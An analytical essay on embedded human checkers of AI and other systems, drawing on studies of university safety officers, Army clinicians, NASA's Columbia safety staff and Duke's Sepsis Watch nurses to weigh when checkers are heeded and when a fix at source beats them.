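# Specialists who check AI inside working teams: when they are heeded and what they replace

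## What an embedded checker is and how to judge its value

An embedded checker is someone an organisation places in a working team, with a job that includes questioning a system's outputs or the team's plans before the team acts on them. A colleague who distrusts the software may be very useful but isn't an embedded checker, because questioning it isn't part of their job and nobody will notice if they stop.

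Embedded checkers existed before AI. Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, followed safety officers who checked scientists in university laboratories. Such cases are useful for studying how to get a busy team to change course, since that problem is much the same whether the mistake came from a person or a program. They are less useful for judging how well people spot errors, because recognizing that a model's output is wrong may be a quite different skill from noticing that a sample is in the wrong freezer.

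Writers on AI oversight usually classify people by their position relative to the machine. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. An embedded checker may be in the loop or on it, but these terms don't describe the checker's position relative to colleagues, which matters a good deal.

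Three other roles look similar. An ordinary user who can override a system, such as a doctor who dismisses a drug warning, checks the software while doing another main task. An outside auditor often examines the work afterwards and does not need the team's continuing goodwill. A developer who tests a system before release looks for faults in general and can often fix them, whereas an embedded checker reviews the finished system's outputs one at a time during live work and usually cannot change the system. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer is typically either an expert in the subject or someone trained to detect AI failures. The roles overlap in practice, since a subject expert who keeps a normal caseload is part user and part checker.

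In software, at least, the amount of work to check is growing faster than the number of people who check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured as merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer. By April 2026, the total volume of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

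Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted declined slightly. The lost human reviews may not have been catching much, or the automated reviewers may now catch the same problems. The damage may also be slow to appear, and He and colleagues call reverts a coarse proxy that misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The data cannot show which explanation is right. The human reviewers were also fellow developers, many of them probably with their own code to write, so the study is evidence about pressure on checking in general, not about dedicated checkers.

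### A simple measure

A rough formula helps to show what a checker contributes:

errors prevented = errors made × detection rate × heeding rate

The detection rate is the share of a system's errors that the checker notices. The heeding rate is the share of the checker's correct objections that change what the team does. (Some errors a checker notices and keeps quiet about. The simplest course is to count those as unheeded.)

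Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. The checker notices half of these errors and the team heeds half of the checker's objections, so the checker prevents 5 errors a day. If the organisation instead makes a fix at source, meaning a change to the system, its data or the workload that makes errors rarer, and the fix halves the error rate, it prevents 10 errors a day.

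A checker who detects half the errors and is heeded on half of those prevents only a quarter of all errors. To match the fix, the checker would need both rates to be about 71%, or would need to detect every error and be heeded on half. The organisation could use both the fix and the checker, though a limited budget might force it to choose. With both, the fix leaves 10 errors and the checker prevents 2.5 of those, which brings the total prevented to 12.5.

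A checker can only detect errors in the outputs they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewer. If a checker sees 68% of outputs and errors are spread evenly across all outputs, the detection rate cannot exceed 68%, however skilled the checker is.

The formula leaves out the downsides of checking, the largest of which is probably the false objection. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes people who override accurate outputs because they trust a system too little or themselves too much. In the invented example, there are 980 correct outputs a day. A checker who wrongly objects to 2% of them raises about 20 false objections, twice the number of correct ones. If the team heeds half of all objections, it spoils about 10 good outputs to rescue 5 bad ones. Whether that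 trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes, and it clearly is if a false objection wastes ten minutes and a missed error kills someone.

As systems improve, a checker also prevents fewer errors for each false objection. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the same checker prevents one error every two days but still raises about 20 false objections a day. Medical Economics reported on an essay in the medical journal JAMA which argued that where AI alone consistently beats humans alone, adding the human may lower the quality of care. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of human and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Individual cases can differ from this average, and where the human is the better of the two, the pair can do worse than the human and still beat the AI. But the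 finding does mean that a second look can't be assumed to help.

The remaining drawbacks of a checker are delay and salary. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to get from first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for size, though the researchers treat this comparison as correlational. Salary recurs every year, while a repair tends to cost most at the start, which is one reason an organisation might prefer a checker even where the repair would be cheaper in the long run.

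### Why checkers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it in 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience reduced the effect, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

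Training does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3%.

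Both experiments used far more errors than most working systems would produce, and both tested people making their own diagnoses. They therefore don't show how well a person would do if their only job were to question the AI's output. That person might do better, or might do worse because real errors are rarer and people easily stop looking for rare things.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings after receiving too many, most of them false. Software warnings in medicine are the standard example, and earlier research found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined records from 112 primary care clinicians around New York between 2010 and 2013. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder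 per patient visit. Acceptance was also lower when reminders were repeated more often for the same patient.

Ancker and colleagues looked for alert fatigue building up over time in six newly launched reminders and did not find it. In their data, the problem was the number and repetition of the alerts. This differs from the common account, given in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, that false alerts gradually make overriding automatic and clinicians then overlook the true ones. An override doesn't prove fatigue, because the clinician may have had a good reason for it, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out.

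Alert fatigue can lower detection if the embedded checker tires of the system's warnings, and lower heeding if the team tires of the checker's. The two rates in the formula are therefore not really independent. A checker who objects more readily will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, which may make the team less likely to heed the next correct objection.

### Why teams ignore checkers

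Formal authority is the right, attached to a post, to give instructions or stop work. It does not guarantee that anyone obeys. Huising separates it from relational authority, the capacity to get people to comply willingly, which a professional builds through dealings with those people. The distinction matters most when the people receiving advice did not ask for it, as when a safety officer advises researchers. Patients consult a doctor to get a problem solved, whereas a safety officer's advice mostly creates one for the researcher, since it serves the organisation and may get in the way of the researcher's own work.

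In such settings, checkers can also depend on the people they check. Huising gives the example of internal auditors, whom organisations hire to keep the accounts in order. The auditors need managers and accountants to follow their advice, because that is how they show the advice is worth having. If the managers resist, more senior managers may step in and change how the auditors work.

No arrangement gives a checker both full knowledge of the work and full independence from the team. A checker inside the team knows the work, hears about plans early and can learn which objections are worth making, but also depends on the people being checked for information, cooperation and perhaps a good appraisal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, lists organisational independence among its conditions for effective human review, meaning that the reviewer should be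 distinct from the team that builds or operates the models. An embedded checker meets that condition only partly at best. An outside auditor meets it easily but knows little about the team's daily practice.

Some protections narrow the gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that where managers measure staff by throughput, staff should be able to override a system without harming their careers. A separate reporting line would help protect the checker's appraisal. Even with both protections, checkers would still find it unpleasant to hold up the same colleagues several times in a week.

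### Posts that serve another purpose

An organisation may want a checker for reasons other than preventing errors. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many offices and procedures exist because laws, professions and public opinion expect them, and that having them brings an organisation legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. Since the expected structure often fits the actual work badly, the organisation lets the two diverge, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It also keeps inspection light, because close inspection would expose the gap.

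A symbolic role here means one that shows outsiders a concern is being handled but has little effect on the work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI under the name "fictional human oversight", where a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice exercise independent judgment. Such roles need not involve bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought people in decoupled organisations often work hard to make things turn out right informally, and they took no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall.

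An embedded checker's post can also supply someone to blame. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system over which they had little control fails. The term comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person is harmed to protect the technology. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made serious mistakes, including shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had left a recurring filter problem alone for weeks. The press still blamed human error in its headlines. Elish raises the same concern about the safety driver in Uber's 2018 Tempe crash.

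Substitution, finally, means creating or keeping a checking role instead of fixing the problem at its source. It is the hardest of these to establish. If a system stayed faulty while somebody checked it, that is weak evidence of substitution, because the fault may have had no known remedy, or the checker may have been a sensible stopgap while engineers worked on one. A convincing case needs evidence that a repair was available and some sign that the organisation chose the checker instead.

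### Three questions for every case

The most direct way to test whether a checker detects errors is to plant known faults and count how many it catches, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends doing periodically. *READY or Not* likewise treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. Few organisations publish such figures. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that research on how people oversee AI at work is only beginning and that most existing experiments use artificial tasks.

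Evidence of whether the team heeds the checker has to come from decisions that changed after the checker objected. Counts of meetings attended or reviews signed are not enough, since a checker with a purely symbolic role would also attend many meetings and sign many reviews.

To judge whether an embedded checker replaced a fix at the source of the errors, we need to find out what the organisation knew about them, what a repair would have cost, and whether anyone used the checker's findings to make one.

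## Safety officers in university laboratories

Most organisations have only one kind of checker, so it is hard to tell whether a checker's success comes from the post, the person or the team. Huising studied a university with two groups of safety specialists. They had the same mandate and similar expertise, and oversaw the same scientists, but the scientists treated them very differently. The case does not involve AI, but it is one of the better pieces of evidence on why a team heeds one checker and resists another.

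### Two groups with the same job

Eastern University is Huising's pseudonym for a large research university in the eastern United States with more than 500 laboratories. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials there, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones such as viruses and toxins. Both groups helped laboratories get the internal licence they needed to use these materials. They also trained researchers, inspected their work and had to make sure that they followed the rules on handling, storage and disposal. Everyone in both groups had at least a bachelor's degree, and most had a master's. Huising compares the two groups across the 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material and therefore dealt with both groups.

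For the first four months Huising shadowed the two groups five days a week and joined in the work, collecting waste and delivering supplies. Huising then returned for several days a month over another 22 months, and held 61 formal interviews and 95 informal conversations.

The groups differed in how much of the job they did themselves. The health physicists did all of it, including the menial parts. They delivered disposal containers, took away radioactive waste, checked for contamination with Geiger counters, took wipe samples from floors and sinks, and cleaned up large spills. This work took them into each laboratory two or three times a month, usually unannounced. The biosafety officers kept the expert work, such as reviewing research plans and assigning risk levels, and left the rest to contractors, the facilities department and the laboratories' own technicians. They visited about once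 a year, by appointment.

Huising traces this difference to the preferences of the people who founded each group, the health physicists in 1949 and the biosafety officers in 1977, when only a handful of laboratories used the relevant materials. Neither group changed its approach as more laboratories began using them. This history suggests that the biosafety officers' distance came before researchers' hostility, rather than in response to it.

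### From collecting waste to willing compliance

The health physicists visited laboratories regularly, so they knew what people actually did at the bench, who had slept through the training and which groups were under strain. The biosafety officers lacked this knowledge, though they knew the science well from reading journals, research protocols and the laboratories' web pages. One health physicist with 40 years' experience told Huising that a tense laboratory was often close to publishing something, and "that's when they make mistakes", so it needed more frequent visits.

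Without such knowledge, a checker could give wrong advice. A graduate student asked a biosafety officer where to put a radioactive needle with blood on it. Even after several clarifying questions, the officer gave the wrong answer because she was unfamiliar with the everyday problem of mixed waste.

The health physicists also had fewer illusions about their standing than the biosafety officers, who hoped to relate to researchers as peers and went out of their way to befriend the senior scientists. The health physicists knew that many researchers regarded them as a nuisance. One faculty member introduced a health physicist to his laboratory by saying that he was there "to tell you about some bullshit".

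Safety officers could offer practical help. At one department meeting, staff spent 70 minutes discussing how to move the chemical and biological materials of several laboratories. They learned they would have to hire expensive outside technicians, because the biosafety officers would not move the materials themselves and did not trust graduate students to do it. The chair then asked the health physicist whether radioactive materials needed a separate meeting. He replied that he could cover them in under five minutes. If the laboratories stopped using radioactive material two days before the move, his group would survey everything, check the packing and move it for them. A faculty member and an administrator thanked him afterwards, and the faculty member became much more welcoming when the physicist came to work in the laboratory. The researchers might have resented the two-day safety condition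 if it had not come with such a generous offer.

Frequent visits also made it easier to correct people. A health physicist once found a contaminated needle in the ordinary trash. The researcher said her group had been told to dispose of needles that way and that the training was confusing. He listened to her complaint several times, told her to move the needles into a proper container, and left her supplies and his phone number. Within a week, the health physicist's group had retrained the laboratory. The biosafety officers found similar problems with needles and broken glass, but they found them at annual inspections and issued formal reprimands. The researchers, who were confused about the rules, complained angrily to managers.

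The closest comparison between the health physicists and the biosafety officers is on a rule they shared, that laboratory doors must stay closed. Researchers hated it because they were constantly carrying things in and out. One said that her group would have to get up and close the doors about 40 times a day. When a health physicist heard this kind of complaint, he sympathised, repeated the rule and got a promise to try. Over the next two days he came back, put his head round the door and waved. The biosafety officers admonished people once a year and didn't know how unpopular the rule was.

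The health physicists' relational authority grew out of menial work, which gave them a reason to be in the laboratory. There they learned what researchers needed and where they cut corners, so they could do useful favours and correct mistakes privately. Researchers who owed them something and felt understood were more willing to comply. Formal authority remained in the background throughout, since a laboratory still needed its licence. The health physicists learned which researchers they could tease into compliance and which they had to threaten.

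### How complaints reached the managers

For decades the difference between the groups had no visible consequences. Then in 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected the university and found no major violations, but nobody could show the inspectors the procedures that kept the laboratories compliant. To avoid fines, the university agreed to build a management system that would shift routine responsibility from the safety specialists to the academic departments.

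For this to work, the specialists had to write down what they knew. Both groups appeared to comply but avoided doing so. But the university had also hired coordinators in each department, added managers above the specialists, and held regular meetings, so researchers now had a way to raise complaints.

Huising recorded seven complaints about the health physicists and 13 about the biosafety officers. The health physicists settled all seven inside the laboratories. The biosafety officers settled two, and the other 11 reached managers.

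The managers already wanted to standardise the biosafety officers' work, and each complaint gave them a reason to look into it. When researchers objected to closing their doors, the coordinators asked which regulation required it. The biosafety officers admitted that none did and that the rule came from their own professional judgment. The university dropped the rule and replaced the signs on the doors. Managers also made the biosafety officers write standard procedures for waste, laboratory moves and risk levels. The departments could then oversee much of this work without them. The health physicists took over responsibility for disposing of biological needles and glass in exchange for more staff and money.

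### How far the comparison goes

The same researchers responded differently to the two groups, often when facing nearly the same rule, so the difference cannot be explained by one group having more difficult clients. The study is good evidence that a checker's regular, useful presence makes people less inclined to resist.

Still, this evidence comes from two groups at one university, and other differences between the groups could matter. A health physicist who finds contamination can show the researcher a Geiger counter reading, whereas a biosafety officer may have only a judgment that some practice is risky. Researchers might defer to the reading no matter who took it. Huising considered the materials and concluded that their known risks were not substantially different, but equally dangerous hazards can differ in how easy they are to demonstrate.

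A bigger limitation is that the study measures complaints, not accidents. Before the new management system, the university's records showed no difference between the groups in failures, accidents or other problems. The health physicists' methods may therefore have made people happier without improving safety. Accidents may also have been too rare, or too rarely recorded, for a real difference to show up. It is also uncertain whether researchers complied. The one who gave in about the door said only that she would try, and nobody counted how often it was shut afterwards.

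In terms of the formula in the previous section, then, the study suggests that menial work raises both the detection rate and the heeding rate, but it measures neither. It also doesn't compare costs. Visiting each laboratory two or three times a month takes far more staff time than visiting once a year, and part of that time goes on favours. (The most senior health physicist once climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters, which had nothing to do with radiation.)

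Huising cautions that the findings may not apply everywhere. The researchers outranked the safety specialists in the university's informal hierarchy, and expertise alone may be enough to win over people of lower status. In medicine and law, other occupations already do much of the menial work, so a specialist may not be able to take it on. Complaints also do little damage unless a system collects them and passes them to someone with power.

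The complaints about the biosafety officers may have helped the university. They exposed a rule that no regulation required, and they led to written instructions that laboratories had badly needed. After one 90-minute briefing from a biosafety officer, the manager of a new institute had left with a handwritten list of 19 things to do. The health physicists' skill at soothing people protected their own rules from the same scrutiny, whether or not those rules were sensible. One researcher had asked whether the university could fit self-closing doors. These would have fixed the problem at its source, but the health physicists' patient coaxing may have made it easier for everyone to go on without them.

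### Does closeness make a checker lenient?

One health physicist told Huising that when people in the group find a problem in a laboratory, they fix it, nobody complains, and "there is no record". This spares the researcher embarrassment and keeps the checker welcome. But if five laboratories make the same mistake, managers may never find out that the training is at fault.

Safety officers may also be too lenient. Eating and drinking were forbidden, but a health physicist who found a coffee cup in the trash advised against taking the rule "too far", because you have to balance the small things against the big ones. That is sensible if the checker remains strict about the big things. The health physicist who found the needle insisted on a correction, but we can't tell from a few incidents what the group let pass over the years.

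A study of the US Army suggests one way to get the benefits of closeness with less of this risk. DiBenigno (2016) spent 30 months studying mental health clinicians who advised army commanders on their soldiers' treatment and duties. Commanders wanted units ready to fight and tended to see the clinicians as taking soldiers away from them. DiBenigno compared four brigades. In two of them, each clinician dealt with particular units over a long period and so got to know their commanders, but worked in a clinic with other clinicians. Commanders in those brigades followed 90% of the clinicians' recommendations, according to MIT Sloan's *Can organizational change help the Army address PTSD?*, compared with 18% in the other two, where clinicians and commanders rarely had personal contact.

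DiBenigno calls the successful arrangement "anchored personalization". The personal tie helps the clinician understand the commander, and daily contact with colleagues keeps the clinician from adopting the commander's point of view.

Part of the gap between 18% and 90% may come from a change in the advice. Clinicians who knew the units made recommendations that commanders could accept more easily, such as letting a soldier join a training exercise in a less stressful role with closer supervision. A checker can always raise the share of accepted recommendations by asking for less, but advice that is easier to accept isn't necessarily worse for the soldier. In one of the brigades with little contact, a soldier under 24-hour observation had to sleep on a cot at the unit's front desk. In one with close contact, a soldier under the same observation slept at a sergeant's house, which was kinder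 and probably better for recovery.

### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

At NASA, the problem was money more than friendship. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that safety staff were "largely silent" on the team that assessed the debris strike, in the mission evaluation room and on the mission management team. The investigators had expected to find them deeply engaged at every level of shuttle management.

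The board blamed this largely on the safety staff's dependence on the shuttle programme. The programme paid the safety organisations at NASA's centres to check its work, so its budget affected how much checking it received. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters. The chief advised the programme manager on safety and ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, and so had to independently assess their own work. At the Kennedy Space Center, quality staff belonged to the directorate that prepared the shuttles for flight, and the board worried that they would become too "familiar" with the programme.

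Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. In meetings they could either approve the engineers' conclusions without much scrutiny or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA set up an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters safety office that July but did not give it that authority. The space flight centres kept their own safety organisations, which still got most of their money from the programmes. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested funding these organisations centrally, but NASA still hadn't done so by 2003. NASA had changed its formal structure while leaving its safety staff financially dependent on the programmes, which is close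 to what Meyer and Rowan mean by decoupling.

After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would grant exceptions to technical requirements, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Exceptions had become routine. Of 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the shuttle and its crew, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff. NASA did set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, and it was among the topics at a House Committee on Science hearing that September, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*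 (2003).

The board's account is persuasive, but it has no comparison group, and dependence can't be the whole explanation. Engineers at Johnson and at NASA's Langley centre, whose job was not safety oversight, wrote worried e-mails about the foam strike, but the e-mails never reached the mission management team. Managers also refused the debris team's request for pictures of the damage, so the team had to prove a danger without the images it needed. Managers like these might also have dismissed an independent safety officer who lacked the power to stop them.

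The health physicists at Eastern University spent much of their working lives in the laboratories, but the laboratories did not pay them directly. Departments transferred money to the central administration, and both safety groups reported each year to the provost, one of the university's most senior officers. An annoyed scientist could make a health physicist's day unpleasant but couldn't easily cut the group's budget, whereas a shuttle manager had much more leverage over the safety staff. The two cases are compatible because checkers can gain from spending a lot of time with a team and still be better off if somebody else pays them.

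Walters (2024), in *Professions, power and paradox in occupational safety and health*, suggests that this is hard to arrange for most safety staff. They are salaried employees of the organisations whose risks they assess, and he argues that this limits their independence even more than it limits company doctors'.

### Does any of this make work safer?

*Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017) reviewed more than 100 publications and found little empirical research on what safety professionals do. It identified 25 factors that shape their role, from legal regulation to personal relationships.

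Later work on influence partly supports Huising. In interviews described in the Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), safety professionals in the Australian energy sector rated relationships above authority and interpersonal skills above technical ones. They believed that citing laws and policies could force a manager to act but would damage their own influence later. Safety coordinators in Danish construction described a similar tension between being "the policeman" and "the pleaser".

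Managers gave a somewhat different picture in another Australian study, which the Safety and Health Innovation Network describes. They rated reasoned argument as the most effective way to influence them, and personal appeals and citing rules as the least effective. But people may overrate how far reason persuades them, and the health physicists' favours were not quite personal appeals. Safety professionals agreed that citing rules worked badly, yet they still did it often.

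*A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?* (Journal of Management Studies), a study of 12 Italian hospitals, found two ways for staff such as quality managers to gain lasting influence. They could share knowledge openly and connect different groups, or keep their knowledge opaque and act as niche consultants. The biosafety officers relied on something like the second approach and lost control of their work. That approach may work better for specialists whose clients want their advice than for those whose clients would rather be left alone.

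There is even less evidence that safety professionals prevent injuries. OHS Education Accreditation's *The Value Statement for the OHS Professional* (2013) describes a literature search that found 58 articles, only two of which offered strong evidence of the profession's value. Both came from construction, according to INSHPO, an international network of safety organisations, and both linked employing a qualified in-house safety professional to fewer deaths and injuries. However, companies that hire such people may also be more careful in other ways.

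*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) draws a distinction that helps explain why the evidence is so thin. "Safety work" means activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, training and meetings. The "safety of work" means that people don't get hurt. The safety of work is extremely hard to measure, so organisations tend to offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan don't dismiss safety work that fails to prevent injuries, because an organisation that did no safety work couldn't convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and might not be able to operate.

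In a later study by the same researchers, *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), a researcher interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months and observed work for more than 240 hours. The professionals often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with the aims of line managers, the managers' aims took priority. The researchers reported that none of the work was directed at reducing the risks to workers. The sample was small and included no junior staff, who may do more of the hands-on work. The health physicists at Eastern did some hands-on work, including removing radioactive waste themselves.

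Safety staff also tend to have little say in decisions that could remove a hazard. The Safety and Health Innovation Network cites a 2006 Australian survey in which safety staff spent much more time on procedures and protective equipment than on how work was designed. Earlier research found that managers often consulted them on technical details but rarely before buying machinery. These findings are old, and practice may have changed. They may be a sign that checkers are used in place of redesign, but they don't show that managers chose checkers because redesign cost more. Good relationships may help. In a large French construction company, safety professionals cultivated colleagues in key posts to get into purchasing and design meetings, where they had a chance to get hazards removed before anyone had to work around them.

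## Nurses who carry sepsis alerts to emergency doctors

Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that spreads inflammation through the body and can make organs fail. It is the leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but its early symptoms are vague and doctors have no single agreed way to diagnose it. Experts who review the same cases often disagree about which patients have it.

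In November 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis. Its alerts go to a nurse in another part of the hospital, who reviews each case and phones the emergency doctor. The nurse can question the model's output before anyone acts on it, but is also supposed to get doctors to act on the alerts, so this isn't a pure example of an embedded checker.

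### From risk score to phone call

Duke's team built the model from about 42,000 past hospital stays. It uses facts that are fixed when a patient arrives, such as age and earlier illnesses, and others that change during the visit, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, who helped build it, explain in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) that it also uses clinicians' actions, such as giving antibiotics or ordering a particular test, because these improved its predictions. Every hour the model estimates the chance that each patient will meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria.

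The results appear on a tablet as coloured cards. Black means the patient meets the criteria for sepsis, red means high risk (a score above 60%), orange means medium risk and yellow means low risk. The tablet belongs to a rapid response nurse, an intensive-care nurse who also helps with urgent cases around the hospital. For each black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for that patient.

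The doctor then decides whether to dismiss sepsis, keep watching the patient or start treatment. If treatment starts, the nurse tracks whether the emergency staff take blood cultures, measure blood lactate (which tends to rise in severe sepsis) and give antibiotics on time. The nurse phones again if something is late. On an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk, so one nurse had to phone doctors about roughly 21 patients on top of other duties.

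The nurse could not diagnose sepsis or order treatment. The official procedure was to phone the doctor about every black or red card, whatever the nurse thought of it. The designers had not planned the chart review, which is the step at which a person checks the model. According to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the nurses started doing it themselves so that they would be ready for the doctors' questions.

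### Why Duke put a nurse in the middle

Duke had already tried sending warnings straight to frontline staff. The earlier system showed pop-ups in the electronic record more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them. It caused considerable alert fatigue and did not improve patients' outcomes.

The new model was better, but only 20% of the patients it flagged at the red-card threshold went on to have sepsis. If the hospital had sent those alerts to the doctors, the doctors might soon have been cancelling them too.

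Duke's clinicians also believed that most failures came after detection. The federal treatment standard involves dozens of steps within six hours, and patients often got some of them but not the follow-ups. In the six months to August 2018, only 51% of emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. Nurses can follow up when a blood test is missing, which a pop-up alert can't do.

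One doctor interviewed for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) compared the nurse to an air traffic controller and expected the arrangement to last only "until we figure out a way to do it through the computer interface". This is weak evidence of substitution. Duke had replaced the faulty warning system as well as adding the nurse, and the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, so it wasn't an obvious way to save money.

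Duke did not try one possible fix, which was to explain the model's scores. Its clinical leaders were willing to give up explanations for better predictions, partly because sepsis is treated in much the same way whatever its cause. Nurses then had to deal with doctors who wanted an explanation.

### What a filter is worth

An invented example shows how a nurse could help by dropping some of the alerts. Suppose that 1,000 patients come through an emergency department and 50 of them have sepsis. The model correctly flags 40 of these and wrongly flags another 95 patients, so about 30% of its 135 alerts are right. A nurse reads the charts and drops 70% of the false alerts, along with 5% of the true ones by mistake. That leaves 38 true alerts and 28 or 29 false ones, so 57% of the alerts that reach a doctor are right, and doctors get about half as many calls. However, doctors are no longer alerted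 to 2 patients with sepsis whom the model had correctly flagged.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how the doctors respond. If they act on half of the true alerts with or without the nurse, the nurse makes things slightly worse, because 19 patients get early treatment instead of 20. But if doctors take the better calls more seriously and act on 70% of the true ones, about 27 patients get early treatment. The nurse breaks even when doctors act on just under 53% of the true calls. So a nurse who misses few true cases needs to improve the doctors' response only a little for more patients to get early treatment, though the hospital still has to pay the nurse.

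The nurse does nothing for the 10 patients with sepsis whom the model never flagged. The model makes 105 errors in this example, 95 false alerts and 10 misses. The nurse detects about 63% of these errors but none of the misses, which are the errors most likely to kill someone. One emergency doctor at Duke told Sandhu about at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

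With Duke's real figure of 20% for red cards, the same nurse would raise the share of correct alerts to about 44%. But Duke's nurses were not supposed to drop any alerts, at least at first. They had to phone even when the chart showed that the doctor had already dealt with the problem. After Sandhu's interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call if the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

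### Phoning a doctor about a patient you haven't seen

Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the introduction of Sepsis Watch at Duke. Their report, *Repairing Innovation* (2020), describes how a new system disrupts established ways of working, which someone then has to repair. According to Data & Society, the research institute that published the report, the rapid response nurses did most of this repair work.

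The biggest change was to the hierarchy, because nurses were now phoning senior doctors to suggest a diagnosis. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes a nurse's first reaction to the plan: "Are you kidding me?" These nurses and doctors worked in different parts of the hospital and had previously had little contact.

Sandhu interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019, a few months after the launch. One nurse said it would be hard to press the doctors because "they don't know who we are". Unlike the doctors, the nurses also hadn't seen the patients. Another said of doctors who weren't worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them".

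That is a reasonable attitude for someone looking at a screen, but it means that a doctor who wrongly dismisses a good alert will meet little resistance. The nurse can hold back a bad alert and remind a busy doctor of something, but is poorly placed to change the mind of a doctor who has seen the patient and disagrees.

Some doctors wondered at first whether the calls had to do with lawsuits, and feared they could be sued if they declined to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. They also asked why the model had flagged a patient who looked well. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

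We learn most about the model from one doctor's complaint about blood cultures. The doctor would "pretty much bet you money" that ordering them would bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The call added nothing, because the doctor was already thinking about infection. The order could plausibly trigger the call, since the model's inputs include clinicians' own actions.

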